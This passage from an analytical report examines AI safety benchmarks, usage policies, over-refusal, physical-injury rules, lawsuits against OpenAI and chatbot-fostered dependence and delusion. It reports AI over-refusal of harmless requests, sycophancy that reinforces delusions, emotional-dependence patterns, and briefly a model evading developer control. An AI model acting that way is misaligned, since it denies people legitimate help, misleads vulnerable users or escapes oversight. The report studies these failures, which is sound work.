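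A much larger study also found weak agreement between safety tests, though it didn't divide them by the same harms. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping four on which the models scored too alike and four whose results depended on how the answer was formatted. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, ranked models consistently. Correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, were often near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that needn't be correlated.

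They also found that the format of a test can matter more than the concept it measures. A shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they grouped tests only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer helped predict similar rankings. One multiple-choice refusal test, for example, resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled refusal tests with written answers. This is compatible with the disagreement between scorers in the crossed study, because two judges can give very different unsafe rates and still rank models more like each other than like a multiple-choice test.

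Combining benchmarks into a single safety index doesn't solve the problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how reliably such an index would separate models if the benchmarks and the surrounding software changed. The result was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with only five models, the interval ran from 0 to 0.88. About 59 percent of the random variation came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

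### Safety scores and general ability

An older criticism of safety benchmarks is that many reward models for being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score and compared it with models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including a test of moral knowledge (82 percent) and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions (81 percent). A developer could raise such scores by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

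The criticism applied much less to refusal under attack. For three types of jailbreak, the correlations with capability ran from −28 to −43 percent, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking rose steeply with capability, so a new model may refuse as often as the old one and still do more damage when it complies. Refusal and added ability therefore need separate measurements.

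Later work mostly supports this division. Desai and colleagues found that several types of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell, so a model can score well by reading carefully.

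Wang, Han and colleagues found that the correlation between a safety score and general knowledge can depend on how the score is calculated. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Among 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

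F1 can also rank a program that always answers "unsafe" above models that do better than guessing. If a proportion π of the cases are unsafe, the program scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could at least partly tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

Wang, Han and colleagues found that scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test still had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for models' general knowledge. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they probably measure a real tendency, though a narrower one than "safety". Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and recommend reporting capability, behaviour and company disclosure separately. They found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently across the leading models.

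### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining an acceptable request, and testers measure it with harmless prompts. One standard prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 replied that it could not advise on harming any living being, including a Python process.

Usage policies seldom address needless refusals because the policies bind users. A model that refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses breaks no rule that the nurse agreed to. Such refusals can even harm the people the rules are supposed to protect. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B refused to respond because the reply might seem discriminatory. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

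Studies disagree on whether safer models have to refuse more harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. In a test of borderline prompts, one model, Airavata, refused 41 percent of the harmless ones and complied harmfully with 12 percent of the toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1 percent on both measures. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no clear relationship among 72 models, which refused 11.9 percent of harmless instructions on average. However, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of harmless prompts. Desai and colleagues also found a strong trade-off.

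The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things as safe. If safety means refusing harmful prompts, a generally cautious model will tend to score well on safety and badly on over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas instead counted harmful content, so a model could score well by giving a harmless answer. Which models were tested probably matters too. In the robot study, the more cautious versions within some model families refused more harmless instructions, but this pattern did not appear across all 72 models.

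Leading developers now report how their models handle both harmful and legitimate requests. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and says that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of its recent models. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, so a refusal score alone would have shown only one of these two results.

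Tests of the model may also miss refusals that come from separate filters. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, because it flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. The older Claude Opus 4.8 took over those tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another tester, published one score with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless requests, because the company wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

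## Physical injury

Rules against physical injury make up about 14 percent of the average usage policy. Most of them cover people who ask a model to help them hurt someone else. But injuries also result from self-harm, from following bad advice, and from dangerous actions by machines that a model controls. The policies treat these four cases quite differently.

| Route to injury | Example of a rule | Type of rule |
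|---|---|---|
| Help to an attacker | OpenAI bans weapons development, procurement and use | Ban |
| Harm to oneself | Google bans helping with self-harm | Ban |
| Bad advice | Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommended dose | Mostly conditions on permitted use |
| A machine's own action | Anthropic requires a person who can stop the equipment | Conditions on permitted use |

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together contain 20 clauses on physical injury. By this report's count, 13 concern attackers and six concern harm to oneself. The last, Anthropic's clause on illegally making or selling regulated substances, could belong to either group. None of the 20 concerns bad advice or machines, because the rules on those subjects either set conditions on a permitted use or count as protecting rights.

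### What the rules name

Anthropic's six weapons clauses cover activities such as designing a weapon, writing targeting software and arming a drone. Anthropic forbids buying and selling weapons only when the deal is illegal, whereas OpenAI bans weapons "procurement, or use" without that qualification. Read literally, OpenAI's rule could stop a hunter from using ChatGPT to choose between two legal rifles.

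The rules on violence and terrorism cover more than attacks themselves. Anthropic bans material support for violent extremist groups, so a volunteer who translates such a group's fundraising appeal breaks the rule even if the money never buys a weapon. Its ban on promoting violence also covers violence against animals and property.

Anthropic and OpenAI both extend their self-harm rules to eating disorders. OpenAI adds two clauses for under-18s, one on unhealthy dieting or exercise and one on "dangerous challenges", such as stunts that teenagers dare each other to copy. An adult who wants help planning a risky stunt breaks neither clause. This distinction is reasonable if adults may take risks with their own bodies and children need protection from people who encourage them to take risks.

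Anthropic's November 2026 policy adds rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone, such as a delivery robot, a factory press or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and "stop it at any time". The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Any limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from "a controller independent of model output".

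The last condition matters most when the model makes a mistake. If Claude ordered ten times the right dose, a pump with its own upper limit would not deliver it. The limit wouldn't catch every error, since a dose that is safe for most adults could still be too much for a small child. The child would then depend on the person watching. Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

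OpenAI covers machines under its general ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review, whose listed areas include medical uses and "product safety components." Review works well for loan decisions, which can wait until someone has read them. Anthropic's conditions suit moving equipment better, because nobody can review every turn of a steering wheel in advance.

### A wrong dose and a fictional killing

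A question about a drug dose can break different rules, or none, depending on who asks and why. Someone who asks how much of a medicine would kill a relative is planning an attack. Someone who invents dosing instructions to sell a fake cure is deceiving the buyers. A clinic breaks Anthropic's conditions on medical recommendations if its chatbot tells patients what to take and no qualified person checks the advice. But a patient who asks about her own medicine isn't doing anything a usage policy is meant to stop, even if the answer she gets is wrong.

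An October 2026 lawsuit involves a patient in roughly this position. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to come off her anti-seizure drug before her death. They argue that the chatbot was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the allegation that the reduced dose contributed to her death.

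OpenAI's policy has a clause on tailored advice that requires a licence. The clause applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so it covers a company that sells a medication app but not a patient who asks ChatGPT a question. It doesn't bind OpenAI either.

OpenAI's clause on licensed advice is counted under rights, but advice about a dose could harm a patient's health, so someone sorting the clauses could reasonably put it under physical injury. That would raise physical injury from five to six of OpenAI's 33 clauses and lower rights from 14 to 13.

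A killing in a novel is an easier case because nobody gets hurt. A crime writer who asks for a murder scene breaks neither Anthropic's ban on facilitating violence nor OpenAI's ban on using its services for violence. If the scene revels in gore, it may break Anthropic's clause on glorifying graphic violence, but that clause is meant to prevent offence, not injury.

A fictional setting stops mattering once the text would help a real attacker. If a murderer in a novel builds a bomb and the chapter explains how in working detail, a reader can follow the same instructions. OpenAI also forbids exposing minors to graphic violent content, so a scene that is fine for an adult novelist might break the rules in a story app for 13-year-olds.

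### How laws define a catastrophe

Usage policies ban help with a single stabbing as well as help with a massacre. Laws on the most advanced models set a much higher bar. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

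- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

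The conditions exclude a lot. In each of the invented events below, 60 people die.

| Event | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Would a risk of this event count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist releases a chemical weapon made with a model's expert-level help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gunman plans a shooting with a model's help | Yes | No, guns are not on the list and a human acts | No |
| A model gives fatal medication advice to 60 patients over a year | No | No | No |
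| A model running a chemical plant unsupervised causes an explosion by mistake | Yes | Probably not, since a mistake is not murder or assault | Probably not, unless the model had evaded control |

The definition would exclude even the first case if the risk came from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, but a usage policy has no such exception.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The threshold for harm is sometimes lower for these reports, because a developer that loses control of a model must report it if even one person is injured. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of these reports every year.

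The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is written for developers whose models carry "systemic risk". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the code's list of such risks begins with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The code's definition of a serious incident covers much more than such weapons. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists deaths and severe harm to physical or mental health among the incidents that companies must track and report. A suicide could therefore fall under the European reporting rules, but it would normally be neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident under SB 53.

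Developers' own safety frameworks have a similar emphasis. Anthropic says the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The law therefore gives large developers a reason to collect new evidence about biological weapons for every release, but not to test how the model answers questions about epilepsy drugs.

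### Trials of help with laboratory work

Researchers have tested help to attackers more than the other three routes to physical injury. Two of AILuminate's three hazards on physical injury concern violence or weapons, and researchers have run controlled trials of whether models make people more capable, which refusal tests can't measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory skills, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and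 could try as often as they liked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

Models made no measurable difference to the trial's main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and the 95 percent interval for their ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

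The model group did appear to make more partial progress. In the task on growing cells, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned beforehand, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a very large one unlikely for those models and users.

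Participants' accounts help explain the weak result. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Models gave good step-by-step guidance for routine procedures but often got the details wrong when a task required choosing specific materials. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced they were missing out.

Work at a computer shows a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with novices using them. People can evidently get correct answers from a model long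 before they can do the physical work, so computer-based trials will tend to overstate how much closer a novice is to a real weapon.

The laboratory trial could also understate the danger. Forty percent of participants never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped them find out what had gone wrong, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Real attackers could have better tools and more time to learn. The trial is weak evidence about experts, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked.

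The trial's results are already old. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 was less reassuring. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR's co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for every model.

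The findings led forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute to slightly lower their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also said that if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful, they would consider that chance twice as high.

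### Deaths that have led to lawsuits

Recent lawsuits against OpenAI involve deaths with more ordinary causes than a manufactured virus. Eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the examples of harm include violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice. The deaths in these and other suits are real, but the courts must decide whether ChatGPT caused them.

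The main case of physical injury by an attacker is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province's government sued OpenAI in California, asserting that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that 30 new plaintiffs, some of them survivors, have since brought the total in a related action to 37 claims.

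OpenAI says that when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence, it takes action that includes revoking access. Revoking access may do little to stop someone who already has a gun. The province complains that nobody gave a warning. Whether anyone gives one depends on the company's staff and procedures, so a model could refuse every violent request in a benchmark without making a warning more likely.

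Several lawsuits concern suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, filed another suit. It is one of 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, most of which bring claims against OpenAI for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father alleges that after his son asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it later helped his son schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

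A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed the chatbot, and that this is a defect. If the families win on that point, a court could examine how the chatbot behaves over months of use, which a list of forbidden requests doesn't address.

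The Habib case also shows why replies to suicidal users are hard to test. A request to schedule a post looks innocent unless the reader knows what the user said earlier, so a test that sends one prompt at a time would miss the problem. A better test would run whole conversations and judge whether the replies made things safer. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to calm the situation, offer local crisis resources, encourage people to contact professionals or someone they trust, and direct them to emergency help in the most serious cases.

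OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired behaviour in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent on some mental-health measures, according to Crypto India Magazine's *OpenAI Curbs Chatgpt's Role as a Consultant*. This is encouraging, but the figure is relative and depends on the company's own definition of a bad reply. An 80 percent reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in a hundred to 10, or from five to one.

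Bad medical advice has also led to lawsuits. Besides the Wan family's case, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Safety benchmarks are poor at detecting this danger because many test whether a model gives advice, not whether the advice is right. Under AILuminate's disclaimer rule, a model that recommends a dangerous dose and adds "consult your doctor" would pass, while one that gives the correct dose without the disclaimer could fail.

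The harms that Bernard and Hendrix describe in the states' complaints do not include injuries by machines. The complaints mention the danger of agents acting against their users' intentions, but the examples are computer crimes and deception. Researchers have begun to test models that control physical equipment, as in the study of 72 models directing a robotic health attendant. Such a test can show whether a model refuses a harmful instruction, but a tester would also have to examine the robot's brakes, sensors and force limits to find out whether it would stop before crushing someone's hand. Anthropic's new rules require these safeguards to work independently of the model.

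## Distress

Distress here means psychological suffering that lasts, or that stops someone from sleeping, working or seeing friends. Offence usually passes sooner. A reader offended by a crude joke will usually forget it by the evening, but a pupil whose classmates share a generated song about her weight may dread school for a year. This report covers rules on suicide and self-harm under physical injury, and this section covers rules that protect a person's state of mind for its own sake.

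### Eight clauses and who inflicts the suffering

Only eight of the 173 clauses in the four policies are mainly about distress. SpaceXSI has none.

| Provider | What the clause forbids | Who inflicts the suffering | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing people, or celebrating their suffering | A user | Someone else |
| Anthropic | Coordinating harassment or intimidation | A group that a user organises | Someone else |
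| Anthropic | Promoting harmful ideals of body weight or shape | A user | The people shamed, and the audience |
| Anthropic | Products that use deception to cause emotional harm | A business | Its customers, or others |
| OpenAI | Threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation | A user | Someone else |
| OpenAI | Shaming minors about their bodies | A user | A child |
| OpenAI | Exposing minors to age-inappropriate content | A user or a business | A child |
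| Google | Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or insults | A user | Someone else |

Anthropic's policy prohibits body shaming anyone, while OpenAI's explicitly prohibits it only for minors. An influencer who uses a model to rank adult strangers by waist size breaks Anthropic's policy, but breaks OpenAI's only if the ranking amounts to harassment. Anthropic's clause also covers content that doesn't target a particular person, such as a post that treats thinness as a sign of discipline.

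In nearly every row, a user uses the model to hurt a third person. Only the clauses on deceptive products and on exposing minors could apply when a chatbot upsets its own user. Anthropic's product clause also requires an "intent of causing emotional harm". Suppose a company builds a companion app on Claude and has the character plead with users not to log off. The pleading is arguably deceptive, but the company intends to keep subscribers, not to upset them. Anthropic's clause on manipulative techniques that impair decision-making, which is counted under deception, fits the app better. OpenAI has a general sentence against exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but none of the clauses under it mentions loneliness or attachment.

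Anthropic requires chatbots for the public to disclose that they are AI, and requires a qualified person to review the recommendations of any tool that assesses or treats a mental health condition. The review requirement exempts general wellness content and probably doesn't cover an app that only offers company, however many hours a day people spend on it.

### Dependence, delusions and lost companions

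A user's relationship with the model can also harm them, even when nobody breaks a rule. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot so heavily that friendships, obligations or well-being suffer. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews studies of Replika, a companion app, in which many users described the bot as a source of friendship and some found it hard to disengage.

A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it agrees with a false and often grandiose or paranoid belief, or adds detail to it. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* covers ChatGPT users who experienced this. In many cases the chatbot becomes part of the delusion, for example when the user comes to believe it is conscious and has chosen them. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) reports documented cases among people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation or poor sleep, but also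 among people with no psychiatric history. It uses the term "AI-associated delusions" because the direction of causation is unsettled.

The company can also cause suffering by changing or ending the product. One of the Replika studies in *Irresponsible Counselors* found that users felt intense loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered the relationship. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users had become attached to. OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 but reversed the decision after protests, according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so 15 days later. It later gave 90 days' notice for o3, a reasoning model.

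The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no clause on any of these three subjects. OpenAI's Model Spec covers two of them, dependence and delusions. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. It also extended its guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 added guidance for teenagers, including how the model should relate to them.

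The section on real-world ties has "root" authority, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. The rule against abusive language is weaker. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user who asks the model to roast them should generally get the roast. This difference is sensible because someone who asks for insults expects them, while a person becoming dependent may not notice. OpenAI also commits not to optimise responses for "non-beneficial time-on-site", a rare promise about the provider's own conduct.

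The Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so it doesn't cover decisions to retire a model. It is also a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how OpenAI's models behave. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to avoid "fostering excessive engagement". Its published account of its well-being safeguards focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Reducing sycophancy should help with delusions, but even a frank chatbot can take up too much of someone's time.

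### How common these conversations are

The main public estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October with test results for an updated GPT-5.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Heightened emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| People per week, at 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
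| Acceptable replies on OpenAI's automated test, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 50% |
| The same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 97% |
| Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 42% |

The numbers of people come from Platformer's report on the figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users that February but gave no new percentages. If the percentages had stayed the same, the totals would have been about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

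OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 700 show real signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier correctly flags 80 percent of them, or 560 people, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or 999 people. The company would then report a rate of 0.16 percent, more than double the true rate of 0.07 percent, and nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

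*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is at least ten times lower than their rate in the general population. The essay infers that detection is weak, or that most people with these conditions don't let it show in their messages. The second explanation is quite plausible, because someone with bipolar disorder may spend the week asking about recipes. The figures also have a larger limitation that neither complaint addresses. They count people who show signs, and can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. The problem doesn't seem limited to ChatGPT, since *"AI Psychosis" in Context* cites a study that found conversations with a severe potential to distort reality at comparable rates on Claude.

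The test results also need careful interpretation. On the automated test for attachment, undesired replies fell from 50 to 3 percent, a drop of 94 percent, while clinicians found a drop of 42 percent. The two comparisons used different older models and different conversations, so their results needn't match, but according to the essay, OpenAI probably trained the model on something too close to its own test. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of responses, so even a perfect score would be measured against a standard that experts dispute.

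### Experiments on loneliness

Many studies find that people who use companion chatbots are lonelier on average, but lonely people may be more likely to want one. An experiment can test whether chatbots make people lonelier by assigning people to use them or to stop.

The most informative study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. It randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (*p* = 0.03), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often, and their working hours did not change.

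Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than as a friend, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2 percent of the conversation topics the researchers collected. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. The effect was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but it did not depend on how long they used AI each day.

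The effect is small, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or wider well-being, so the study is better evidence of slightly more company than of relief from distress. Loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower two weeks later, but only 442 people answered that survey, about 76 percent of the two-week group and 66 percent of the other group. Participants also had to accept $40 a week to stay off AI. The most dependent users, whom rules on dependence are meant to protect, might have refused.

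*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies estimate causal effects, and that a well-known 2025 trial compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one. It adds that questionnaires about loneliness could miss a slow loss of social skills in people who don't feel lonely yet.

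### Why one prompt is not enough

A user can become dependent on a chatbot without ever making a request that the model should refuse. In the first week, for example, he thanks the chatbot for help with an essay. By the fourth, he tells it that it understands him better than his flatmates do, and by the eighth he mentions that he skipped his sister's birthday to stay in and talk to it. The important question is whether the chatbot's replies over those weeks encouraged him to stay in.

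Long use also gives rare failures more chances. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability *q* each time, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each reply has a 1 percent chance (*q*) of being harmful, the model would score 99 percent on a one-prompt test. But someone who sends it ten messages a day for a month would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

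Replies in a real conversation depend on earlier ones, which probably makes matters worse. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which the user expresses a little attachment, the chatbot accepts it, and the next message starts from there. It cites AnthroBench, which tested five-turn dialogues for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claims to have feelings. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, and one instance made another more likely in the next turn. OpenAI has acknowledged the general problem in *Helping people when they need it most*, which lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards need strengthening.

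Delusions can grow through repeated agreement in a similar way. Singh and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy drives even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. In a simplified, invented example, a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He assumes that the chatbot agrees with true ideas twice as often as with false ones, so each agreement doubles the odds. If the chatbot actually agrees with everything, ten agreements still multiply his odds by 1,024, and he ends up about 91 percent sure. None of the ten replies would fail a safety test on its own if each only said something like "that's a promising idea."

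### Tests that score whole conversations

In CoMPASS, one model plays a user who tries to form a bond with a second model, which isn't told that the user is simulated. The user is one of four characters, including a 22-year-old computer-science student and a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. Each character starts with something ordinary, such as homework, and then escalates in one of three ways: treating the model as a person, expressing attachment, or handing over decisions to it and replacing human company with it. A fourth version combines all three, and in a control version the character doesn't escalate. CoMPASS tested eight models available in April 2026 five times on each combination of character and version, for a total of 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

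Two judge models scored each reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the bond. The overall score uses six of them:

overall = ⅓ × [*s*₁ + (*s*₂ + *s*₆)/2 + (*s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅)/3]

Here *s*₁ concerns accepting that the model is like a person, *s*₂ and *s*₆ affectionate language, and *s*₃ to *s*₅ dependence. Because of the weights, a model that plays along when a user calls it alive, but keeps urging him to see his friends, could score 1 overall. A model that fully endorses itself as a substitute for friends, but is careful in every other respect, would score 0.33, although its reply is probably more harmful.

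In the main judge's ratings, six of the eight models reinforced the bond significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways than in the control. Models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that training choices matter more than size and that companies could change this behaviour.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The two judges ranked the 800 conversations similarly (a correlation of 0.80) but reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Much of that correlation comes from obvious differences between models, and the average within a single model was 0.47. Two of the three dependence signals also fell below the minimum reliability that Singh and colleagues had set in advance. They treat the ranking of models as the solid result because it was the same under both judges.

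*Lost in Delusion* (2026) scores whether each reply to a deluded user challenges the belief, continues without addressing it, or amplifies it, and scores empathy separately. The separation is wise because *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that a single score for warmth rewards sycophancy, which a good companion has to resist. But the judges in *Lost in Delusion* see only the three previous turns, so they could miss a belief that has built up over a longer conversation.

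*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested commercial apps with nine invented users. On Character.ai, 35.7 percent of replies were harmful, most often because the app supported and mirrored a user who expressed a harmful belief or a risky intention. Hostility was rarely the problem, although nearly all the clauses in the usage policies are about it.

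Even these tests are short. Most CoMPASS conversations ended before the twelfth turn, and dependence can take months to develop. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that writes brief notes on serious warning signs, which ChatGPT consults in later conversations. OpenAI uses the notes only for self-harm and harm to others, so they don't help a user whose attachment grows gradually across chats.

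### Comfort, and what strict rules might remove

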